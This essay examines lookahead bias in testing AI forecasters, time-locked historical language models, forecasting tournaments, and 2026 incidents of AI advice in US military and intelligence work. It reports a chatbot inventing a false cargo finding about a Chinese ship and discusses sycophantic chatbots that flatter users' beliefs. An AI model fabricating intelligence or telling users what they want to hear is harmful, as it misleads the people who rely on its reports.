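If a current AI model is given the files from before a known surprise and asked what will happen next, a correct warning proves little, because it could come from memory instead of judgement. This problem is called lookahead bias. Researchers have tried to avoid it by telling models to ignore what they know about later events, training new models only on old text, and asking about events that have not happened yet.

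### Lookahead bias

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, found a way to measure this problem. They treat an outcome as the sum of two parts:

outcome = best forecast from the information available at the time + e

The remainder, e, is whatever nobody could have known. A forecast that uses only the information of the time cannot be correlated with it, so if

Cov(model's forecast, e) ≠ 0

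the model has used later information.

The researchers tested for leaks of later information by looking for things that nobody could have predicted. They gave Llama 2, a model from 2023, the openings of 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019, and told it to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only information up to the date of the call. The term "COVID-19" did not exist yet, but it appeared in 6.8 per cent of the answers, compared with 12.2 per cent when the model was not told to ignore later information. The instruction therefore prevented a little under half of the most obvious leaks.

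Sarkar and Vafa also asked Llama 2 to pick the winners of American congressional elections from the candidates' biographies. In races decided by 0.5 to 2 per cent, which researchers usually treat as coin tosses, the model was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

Hiding names and dates does not reliably stop a model from recognising a case. GPT-4 identified 70 per cent of the companies after the researchers removed company names from the calls. An old intelligence file about two unnamed armies on either side of an unnamed canal would probably be at least as easy to recognise.

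These tests can prove that a model has used later knowledge, but passing them doesn't rule it out. A model could avoid the word "COVID-19" and still mention supply chains more often than anyone would have in 2019.

### Telling a model to forget

Newer models follow instructions better than Llama 2, so they might also be better at ignoring what happened after a given date. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested three models from 2024 and 2025 by telling them to forget everything after a certain date. Some questions were directly about a later event. Others were about something a later event had affected, so the model had to keep that event out of its reasoning even though the question didn't mention it.

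| Share of answers that respected the date | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, plain instruction | 68% | 65% | 81% |
| Indirect questions, plain instruction | 39% | 51% | 62% |
| Indirect questions, told to think step by step | 33% | 25% | 61% |
| Indirect questions, best order of two reminders | 59% | 66% | 71% |

The two reminders in the last row had the model restate its cutoff date and recall relevant facts from before that date. They helped, but at least 29 per cent of the answers still failed. Asai and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o do worse because it brought up more facts from after the cutoff.

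The indirect questions are closer to what an intelligence agency would ask. Someone testing a model on the situation in September 1973 might ask whether Egypt's army could cross the Suez Canal. The model could answer yes without mentioning the war and give only reasons found in documents of the time, but later accounts of the crossing in its training data might have influenced which reasons it gave.

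*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested the same idea on forecasting. It gave nine models 470 questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and told them to use only knowledge from before a certain date. If models could successfully pretend not to know later events, they should do equally well on questions settled before and after their training ended. According to a summary by Li, Li and Zhou, whose study of the 2026 Iran war appears below, pretending did not reliably reproduce real ignorance.

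Web search also leaks answers to the models. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 61 forecasting questions whose answers were already public. When the researchers filtered out search results that were too recent or revealed the answer, the models' scores fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100. GPT-5.4's score, for example, fell from 64 to 33.

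Filtering by a page's date would not have been enough, because an old page can have new contents. A share-price page created years ago may show yesterday's price. An agency's archive could have the same problem if someone added a note to an old report after the event.

### Models that stop at 1913 and 1930

A time-locked model avoids most of these problems because it never learned the later events. Evans's talk *Vintage Large Language Models* proposes using such models to test forecasting methods. It gives the example of a model trained on data up to 2019, which would not know about the pandemic. Researchers could give it the early reports and see how well it predicted the next six months.

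The largest of these models in early 2026 was talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The training text, 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright had expired on works up to then.

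Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a smaller model, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, going through the collection about two and a half times. Books from Harvard's library made up 97.7 per cent of the text. The rest included British parliamentary debates, scientific papers and trial records from the Old Bailey in London.

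Both teams measured how surprising later events were to their models, an idea that Levine and colleagues took from Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*. Multiplying the probabilities that a model gives to each token in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. The measure, in bits per byte, is

surprise = −ln P(description) / (ln 2 × length of the description in bytes)

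Dividing by ln 2 converts the result into bits, and dividing by the length makes long and short descriptions comparable. In English, a byte is usually one letter or space. At 1 bit per byte, the model gives each letter a probability of one half on average.

Levine and colleagues applied this to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times's "On This Day" feature. The surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines, and tested several models on them:

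| Model | Training text ends | Surprise at earlier events | Surprise at later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| Llama 3.1, a modern model | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 |

The modern model's second figure is based on only 38 events. The modern model's surprise stayed roughly flat across the decades before 2023, while the two historical models' surprise began to rise around their cutoff dates. This is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly worked.

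### Later knowledge that slipped in

The cutoffs did not work completely. An earlier, smaller version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had trained a program to find and remove later documents, but some got through. Later information can also get in through modern introductions or footnotes in old books.

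Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library records, which sometimes dated a volume by the year its series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a volume that mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 got through the filter. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a series of congressional journals that began in 1789.

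To estimate how common such leaks were, they asked the models about 1,744 of the events and checked whether the answers contained correct details that were not in the question. A version of TypewriterLM trained to answer questions gave such details for 0.6 per cent of events after 1913 and for only 20.3 per cent of events before 1913, which its training text could include. If it recalled leaked events as often as the earlier ones, about 3 per cent of the later events would have leaked into the training text. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an earlier one.

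Even a small leak of later information could ruin a test of foresight, because famous events are the most likely to leak and are also the events researchers most want to ask about. Talkie would be a poor choice for testing whether anyone in 1930 could have foreseen the Second World War.

Later knowledge can also leak in after the main training, when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude, a modern model, to judge talkie's answers, and admit that this shapes talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways. Luo and colleagues took nearly every word of their example answers from historical documents. This stricter method should reduce leaks, but their model also recalled far fewer events than talkie did.

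### Surprise is not a forecast

It is tempting to treat a high surprise score as a failed prediction. But the score measures the probability of a particular sentence, which depends on much more than whether the model expected the event. Roughly,

P(description) = P(event) × P(these words, if the event happens)

Suppose one model assigns an event a probability of 90 per cent and another assigns it 1 per cent. For a 60-byte description of the event, the second model's surprise should be higher by log<sub>2</sub>(0.90/0.01), or about 6.5 bits, which is 0.11 bits per byte. TypewriterLM's average surprise rose by 0.37 bits per byte after 1913, more than three times as much. Changes in expectation could account for the whole rise only if the model had assigned the later events probabilities close to zero.

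A simpler explanation is that the later descriptions contain words that did not exist in 1913, such as the names of new countries and inventions. Luo and colleagues also included the year in the text they scored, so an unfamiliar date would have added to the surprise. A model could assign a high probability to a coming war in Europe and still give a very low probability to a sentence about tanks at Cambrai in 1917.

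A low surprise score can also be misleading. "War breaks out in the Balkans" would probably have a low score in 1913 because people had written similar sentences many times. The score would not show whether the model predicted another war the following year. Comparing two sentences that differ only in the outcome would remove much of this problem, though the model might still give a higher probability to whichever outcome people wrote about more.

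Levine and colleagues called their work an early attempt to understand how such a model anticipates the future, and Luo and colleagues used their results mainly to check the cutoff. Neither team presented its results as a forecasting score.

### Other time-locked models

He, Lv and colleagues came closer to a real forecasting test in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025). They trained a series of models called ChronoGPT-Instruct, one for each yearly training-data cutoff from 1999 to 2024. To check whether later information had leaked into the training data, they asked each model to complete a list of American presidents. None correctly named the winner of an election held after its cutoff. For the 2008 winner, every model with a cutoff from 2003 to 2007 answered "George W.", repeating the last president on the list.

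They then used the models to predict share prices from company news between 2007 and 2023. An investment strategy based on the time-locked models had a Sharpe ratio (average return relative to risk) of 0.95, compared with 1.76 for a strategy based on a modern model whose training data might have included the outcomes. They conclude that at least 54 per cent of the modern model's apparent skill was real. The rest could be lookahead bias, or the modern model could be better, since the modern models they compared were trained on far more text.

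A time-locked model can find signals in the news that help predict share prices, but there are far more past price movements to learn from than strategic surprises.

Ranke-4B, which four economic historians introduced in 2025, covers an earlier period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on similar Polish-language models, describes it as a family of models with 4 billion parameters, trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Researchers can therefore ask the same question of models with cutoffs before and after a crisis. Another family, StoriesLM, was trained on American newspapers and has cutoffs between 1900 and 1963, a range that includes both Pearl Harbor and Cuba. Its models have only 110 million parameters.

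Tests of foresight are hard to interpret when models are small and trained on limited text, because a model may miss an event through lack of ability rather than a blind spot. Levine and colleagues partly addressed this by training a "modern twin", a model with the same design as talkie but trained on modern web pages. Talkie did worse than its twin on tests of knowledge, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

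*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares how well language models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they gave to authentic answers, but commercial models did better when the test required written answers. A researcher who wants a convincing assessment in the style of 1913 might therefore get a better one from a commercial model, even though it has been trained on text about the war that began in 1914.

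### Books are not intelligence files

Even a time-locked model with no later text in its training data would mostly reflect what published authors expected. An agency's record also contains intercepted messages, agents' reports and hurried cables that nobody meant to publish. A model trained on Harvard's books could not have learned about Tokyo's request for reports on the ships in Pearl Harbor, or about an equivalent message in 1913. It would also miss what officials of the time took for granted in private.

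Books have their own delays and biases. An author may spend years writing about a crisis that an embassy reports on the same day. TypewriterLM's text comes mostly from American publications, with some British ones and nothing in other languages. If it failed to foresee the First World War, the failure might reflect the limits of Harvard's book collection more than what the governments in Berlin and Vienna knew.

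The choice of which old texts to keep can also give a model information about later events. Sarkar and Vafa describe a model trained only on news about companies that later survived. Even if every article were from before the cutoff, the model would be too optimistic about small companies, because the ones that failed would be missing. Evans calls this a "shadow of the future". Similarly, librarians and historians are more likely to have preserved and scanned a pamphlet warning of a war if that war later happened.

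Published text has some use as a substitute for secret files. An agency's governing assumptions are often shared well beyond it, and in the conflict forecasts described earlier, newspaper text helped predict violence in long-peaceful countries. A time-locked model could show whether such an assumption was common among educated readers, but not what a particular agency would have believed after reading its own secret files.

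### The first week of the 2026 Iran war

Researchers can avoid the problems of old text by asking about events that happened after a model's training ended. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) did this in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, using the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, wrote 42 questions whose answers they could check, and put them to five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5.

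For each question, a model received news articles published before that moment. The researchers drew on 12 outlets and left in repetitions and contradictions, as an analyst would find them. The collection grew from 158 articles on 27 February to 1,787 by 6 March. The oldest articles dropped out when the text became too long.

The score for a set of N questions was

score = 1 − (1/N) Σ |p − y|

where p is the model's probability and y is 1 if the event had happened by the time of writing and 0 if it had not. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and one who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.5. The five models averaged 0.72.

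The models did best on the economic effects of the war, such as oil prices and gas supplies, with an average score of 0.79. They scored 0.74 on the outbreak and first exchanges of fire, and 0.67 on both the spread of the war and political signals such as Iran's change of leader. Their lowest average was 0.55, on 3 March, after nine countries had become involved and Israel had sent troops into Lebanon. Answering 50 per cent every time would have scored almost as well.

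This pattern is plausible, because a closed strait affects oil prices fairly predictably, while a new leader's intentions may be unknown even to close colleagues. But the scoring rule rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 per cent scores an average of 0.58, while one who says 100 per cent averages 0.70. GPT-5.4's score of 0.63, the lowest of the five, may partly reflect caution. Li and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank the models.

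The answers from 27 February, the day before the attack, are the most relevant to surprise. All the models identified a serious risk of war. Claude wrote that the American build-up had become a "trap" because the United States would lose too much credibility if it withdrew without a major concession. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave more weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva and suggested that the build-up might be a way to gain leverage. Claude scored 0.81 on that day's three questions, compared with 0.63 and 0.65 for the other two.

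Once the attack had begun, several models also avoided a mistake that analysts made over Cuba and Egypt, which was to assume that an adversary would act as it had before. Iran had responded weakly to strikes in June 2025, but Claude and Gemini argued that circumstances had changed, partly because Iran's government had already survived one attack.

The models' forecasts of how the war would end were less impressive. Before the first strikes, all five predicted a fairly quick resolution through diplomacy under pressure. In the first phase of the study, which includes the first day of fighting, GPT-5.4 predicted tactical de-escalation within one to four weeks, and Claude predicted two to eight weeks of intense combat before a ceasefire framework. By 6 March, Claude estimated 6 to 12 weeks for a formal framework, and GPT-5.4 predicted that the conflict might remain frozen for a long time.

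If a forecaster is unbiased, nobody should be able to guess which way the next revision will go. The models mostly revised their forecasts towards a longer war, which could mean their first forecasts shared an assumption of quick containment. It could also mean the news that week was worse than anyone had reason to expect. One war is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Li and colleagues published while the fighting continued, so they could not check the longer-range predictions.

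The study also gave the models more help than an analyst would have had on 27 February. Newspapers had already reported the build-up, so the models had to interpret a visible threat rather than find a hidden one. The researchers chose which moments to study after the events, partly by asking five people in the region which ones they remembered most vividly. One of the first day's questions mentioned "the announcement of Operation Epic Fury". The articles may also have included later news. The study dates one of Claude's answers to 28 February, but that answer discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which the study's timeline puts on 3 March.

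### Live questions against expert forecasters

Tournaments provide much larger tests without lookahead bias, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. The best AI systems now do about as well in them as the best people. Metaculus runs a regular contest between bots (AI forecasting systems) and a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of the best bots as a team. A score of zero means the two teams tied, and a negative score means the professionals were ahead.

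| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, and averaging in weak forecasters can make a team less accurate overall.

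People and bots also compete together in the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that in late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer competition. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes one of these systems, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench, another continuing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One system ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often concern one-off events. However, the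 institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) objects that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question. Of 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August, 442 did worse than that price, and none reliably beat it. The two that came closest were the leading AI system and the superforecasters' median. On these questions, an AI system can match the experts largely by copying the market. This would be a serious weakness in an AI advisor, because if the market did not expect an attack, the advisor would make the same mistake.

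Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar criticism and gives an example from 2023. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, markets swung towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the argument, and one example cannot show how often people beat the market this way.

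### Rare events and breaks with the status quo

A good tournament average would reassure an intelligence agency more if it also held for questions on which the world suddenly changed. The published results divide the questions in other ways, which don't show how well the systems predicted rare events. Metaculus reports the spring 2026 scores by the form of the answer, and the bots were behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and ahead on numerical ones. ForecastBench separates market questions from questions it generates from data such as share prices and conflict records.

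Such a breakdown would need many more questions. The spring comparison used 99 and had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. If ten of those questions (a hypothetical number) had ended in a break with the status quo, the margin for those ten would be at least three times as wide, assuming their scores varied as much as the others.

There is some reason to expect language models to miss surprises. In its standard instructions, Metaculus reminds its own bots that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice for most questions, and human forecasters follow it too, but similar reasoning was behind many of the failures described earlier. The winning bots come from other developers, who may use different instructions.

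Tournament questions also leave out a large part of an analyst's job, which is thinking of the event in the first place, because the question writer has already done that. An officer who asked in 1941 for the probability of a Japanese air attack on Hawaii that December would already have overcome much of the problem Wohlstetter and Schelling described. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, and argues that researchers should next find out how quickly its performance declines on other kinds of question.

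### The direct test

The most direct test of the inheritance claim would be to train a model on one agency's records up to a known failure and see whether it makes the same mistake. None of the projects described here has done this, and Luo and colleagues' survey of historical language models does not mention one trained on a single agency's files. An agency could have run such a test in secret, since the test would need the agency's own classified records.

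One obstacle is that an agency's files may contain too little text. The study of 1970s State Department cables described earlier covered almost two million cables. If they averaged 500 tokens each (an invented figure), they would total about one billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text. Researchers would probably have to start with a general time-locked model and then fine-tune it on the agency's files.

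The models' cutoff dates are another obstacle. The models described here can't be fairly tested on the 1973 war or the Iranian revolution, because StoriesLM stops at 1963 and ChronoGPT-Instruct starts at 1999. ChronoGPT-Instruct covers the Iraq estimate of 2002 and the Hamas attack of 2023, but many of the relevant files are still secret. Pearl Harbor may be the best candidate, since historians have had access to many of the American records for decades and both StoriesLM and Ranke-4B have cutoffs before and after 1941.

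## What has gone wrong where AI already advises military and intelligence staff?

Nobody has published that direct test, but American agencies already use AI advisors every day, including in war. Two incidents in 2026 suggest how such advice, or the data behind it, can go wrong. The US government has not published its findings on either, so much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

### How far agencies use AI

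The CIA used simpler kinds of AI before it had chatbots. According to Fortune (2024), its software translated documents and alerted analysts outside working hours to developments that might be important. The alerts could not describe the development because the description would be classified, so an analyst had to come in to look at it and do all the interpretation.

Newer systems do some of the interpreting. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, released a strategy to give leading AI models to three million civilian and military staff at every classification level. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, relaying a CNN investigation, reports that AI tools and safety standards vary across the government. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, has said that the agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta,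 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

The best-documented use is choosing targets. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the American military used AI more in the 2026 Iran war than in any earlier conflict. Its main AI system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, traces it to a 2017 project that sorted drone footage. Since late 2024 it has also included Anthropic's language model Claude. Commanders can ask for a list of targets of a certain type, rank them by importance and get a new list within minutes of an attack. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a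 day.

CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reports that the military used Claude in the opening attack of the war despite a government-wide ban. The ban followed a dispute over Anthropic's demand for limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Klare writes that the Pentagon has since turned to OpenAI and other companies.

It is less clear how much of Maven's output comes from AI. Maven uses about 170 sources of information, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the original project, thought it fair to ask how much of the work was AI and how much was older software for matching and combining data. He was speaking on a panel recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. He had no doubt that Israel was using versions of its own targeting systems against Iran. Another panellist, Steven Feldstein of the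 Carnegie Endowment, had heard the same, but only anecdotally.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. A week later, President Trump blamed Iran without giving evidence. The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault, and two people confirmed this to the Washington Post, whose story appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

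Sources give different death tolls. Lawfare reported at least 175 deaths while the investigation was under way, and Klare reported more than 170 in May. Iranian state broadcaster PressTV reported 168 in July, in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). O'Connor reported 156, including 120 children, in late November, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The later figures are lower, perhaps because investigators had identified more of the dead by then.

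The error seems to have begun with a record that was once correct. The school stands less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and used to be inside the base's perimeter. A wall between them appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images that Amnesty International analysed and Air Force Times describes. Most of what is known about the later steps comes from a Los Angeles Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*:

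1. The United States had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility.
2. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so commanders never received the information.
3. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.
4. US Central Command, which ran the war, reviewed its targets before the attack. It is unclear whether it also used "target vetting", an optional check on the intelligence behind each target.
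5. On the first day of the war, the military struck the building.

It is not clear when the building became a target. Planners reportedly added hundreds of places to their lists in the weeks before the war. But they had also been preparing targets in Iran for years, and may have chosen this one when the building still belonged to the base, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*

The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing faults in 2020. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Minab was therefore probably not the only bad entry. At a hypothetical rate of one similar error per thousand targets, the 13,000 strikes would have included 13 such mistakes.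 An outdated database will also lack new military sites, but those omissions do not cause strikes on schools.

The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old images. If so, they dated from about 2019, at least three years after the wall appeared. Newer images might have shown children in the playground, but even the old ones should have shown a building separated from the base. The label in the database may therefore have done more harm than the age of the images, much as faulty labels did in the earlier medical examples.

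This could also explain why repeated reviews did not help. Reviewers who start from the same label and the same picture are likely to make correlated errors, so the third reviewer may catch very little that the first missed.

### What part did AI play at Minab?

Nobody has published evidence that AI chose the school as a target, and the reports conflict. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on unnamed sources to call the early speculation about AI wrong. O'Connor cites media reports that list over-reliance on AI among the causes.

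These accounts may partly describe different things. Maven could have proposed the building as a target, moved it up a list, or displayed a target that people had chosen years before. Records of when and how the building first became a target would help show which of these happened. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had been used to identify the school.

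At the Council on Foreign Relations panel, Shanahan agreed that AI probably matters most in "dynamic" targeting, when operators find targets during the fighting. A fixed building with an old database entry, struck on the first day, looks more like a "deliberate" target chosen in advance. This is weak, indirect evidence that AI did not discover the target, though AI could still have raised its priority.

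A mistaken strike during a campaign that relied heavily on AI does not show that AI caused the mistake, because armed forces made similar mistakes before they had AI advisors. In 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

Minab resembles an inherited error because the false information was already in the official record before the war. Two parts of the inheritance claim, the institution's error and the faulty record, are fairly well supported, but it is unclear whether an AI system relied on the entry when it gave advice. If one did, the error took the live-database route, in which a model can work exactly as intended and still be wrong.

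An AI system might also have caught the mistake by comparing the target list with public information, since the school had its own website and was active on social media. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope AI will do this in future. No one has shown that such a check took place before the strike.

The Pentagon appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate the strike on a school in Iran. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In July, CNN reported that the military had also delayed a standard intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the general's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings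 from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, O'Connor writes.

This delay matters for future advice as well as for accountability. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that past civilian casualties often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged. AI that copies existing military tasks could make the same errors faster. Lewis thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine had made the decision.

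### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the American military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident on CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources. Two said armed personnel were planning to board the ship, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air.

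The military called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", though that is one person's judgement of what might have happened next.

The analyst had asked the chatbot to examine the ship's cargo manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Accounts differ on who discovered the mistake. The Jerusalem Post says an analyst from a special operations command found that AI had produced the intelligence report, while Raw Story says the special operations analyst had used the chatbot. One of the accounts may have confused two people.

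CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It is also unclear from the accounts which chatbot the analyst used, how the analyst worded the question and whether anyone compared the answer with the manifest before circulating it.

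Many news outlets covered the incident, including the shipping press (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). But these stories all relied on CNN, so they do not independently confirm the incident. Counting them as separate reports would repeat the mistake analysts made over Iraq in 2002.

Unlike the entry for the school, the claim about the cargo seems to be a new error that the chatbot produced. Part of it may still have come from its training data. A model trained on many stories about smuggling to Iran might be more likely to label a Chinese ship in the region suspicious than a Danish one. Researchers could test this by giving the chatbot the same manifest with a different flag and route. If the answer changed, the model would be relying on something other than the cargo.

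Nuclear components are presumably very rare in ordinary cargo, so even a fairly accurate chatbot would probably raise many false alarms for each real case, as the search for historic cables did. Someone who sees one flagged manifest without knowing how many others the chatbot has read could easily think the evidence is strong.

The mistake about the ship was easier to catch than the one about the school. The original manifest presumably still existed, so somebody could reread it. A plan to board a Chinese ship was also unusual and dangerous enough to make people look closely at the reason for it. The school's entry was one of thousands like it and would have looked routine.

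This is only partly reassuring, because the check came after the intelligence report had circulated and, according to two sources, after aircraft had taken off. Less dramatic errors may get no such check. There is no public count of the false reports that chatbots have produced for the military, or of those that people have caught.

### Do people check the advice?

American commanders say that humans make the final decision to strike, but how much protection this gives depends on whether they check the AI's advice or merely approve it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the British policy institute Chatham House, who worries that this bias could make approval of targets "a mere formality".

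Part of the problem is how little time people may have to review targets. Feldstein asked at the panel whether 70 seconds or a couple of minutes was enough for a meaningful review. The military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long each target was reviewed, because many people can work at once and may have spent months on a deliberate target. But Shanahan said that for dynamic targets, the whole process from nomination to approval can take less than ten minutes, and he warned that pressure to find more targets could lead to "rubber-stamping".

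Some experimental evidence suggests that people rely on AI too much. In January 2026 researchers at the Wharton business school found that users of language models spent less and less time checking the results or using their own judgement. Users followed the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, according to Defense One (2026). The researchers called this "cognitive surrender".

Defense One applies this finding to the military, but it was about users of language models in general. Training and formal reviews might make intelligence officers more careful than those users, though deadlines might make them less careful. The closest comparison described earlier is the hospital doctors who saw patients' records and still corrected very little of a program's bias.

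A reviewer can accept most of a system's advice without over-relying on it, though. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time and the reviewer working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, the reviewer will usually do better by accepting the advice. Most of the bail judges described earlier made things worse when they overrode an algorithm. The harm comes when reviewers don't use good information that the system lacks. To measure over-reliance, an agency therefore needs to look at the cases where the advice was wrong and ask what the reviewer could have known. The Wharton finding is worrying because the users reportedly knew about the error.

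Better systems may also make reviewers less alert. Someone who reviews 100 recommendations a day will see about five mistakes a day if the system is 95 per cent accurate, but only one every ten days if it is 99.9 per cent accurate. With the more accurate system, the reviewer gets little practice at finding mistakes and has less reason to expect one. Total mistakes should still fall if the number of recommendations stays the same, but Semafor points out that automation also makes more strikes possible. If the error rate halves while the number of strikes triples, mistaken strikes rise by half.

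Defense One also quotes a warning that experienced analysts may become less willing to use the intuition that helps them identify rare exceptions. John McCone's correct hunch about Cuba suggests this could be a loss. But experienced analysts' intuition also supported the governing assumptions about Egypt and Iraq, so an agency would not always be better off following it.

### Models that agree with their users

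A reviewer will find it even harder to notice a mistake if the advisor tends to agree with whatever the reviewer already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. According to a February 2026 Princeton paper, a popular chatbot's ordinary behaviour had a similar effect on people to giving them evidence that confirmed their beliefs, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth" (quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, 2026).

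In an invented example, two analysts disagree about whether a ship is carrying weapons parts. One puts the chance at 60 per cent and the other at 40 per cent. Each asks a chatbot three questions, and every answer gives that analyst a new reason to believe what they already suspected. Both analysts treat each answer as doubling the odds in favour of their view.

| Estimated chance of weapons parts | Analyst who suspects the ship | Analyst who doubts it |
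|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 60% | 40% |
| After one answer | 75% | 25% |
| After two answers | 86% | 14% |
| After three answers | 92% | 8% |

Both analysts are now much more confident, but their average estimate is still 50 per cent. If the chatbot would have agreed with each analyst whatever the ship was carrying, its answers are not evidence about the cargo, and neither analyst should have changed their estimate. This is true even if every reason it gave is accurate, because it left out the reasons on the other side.

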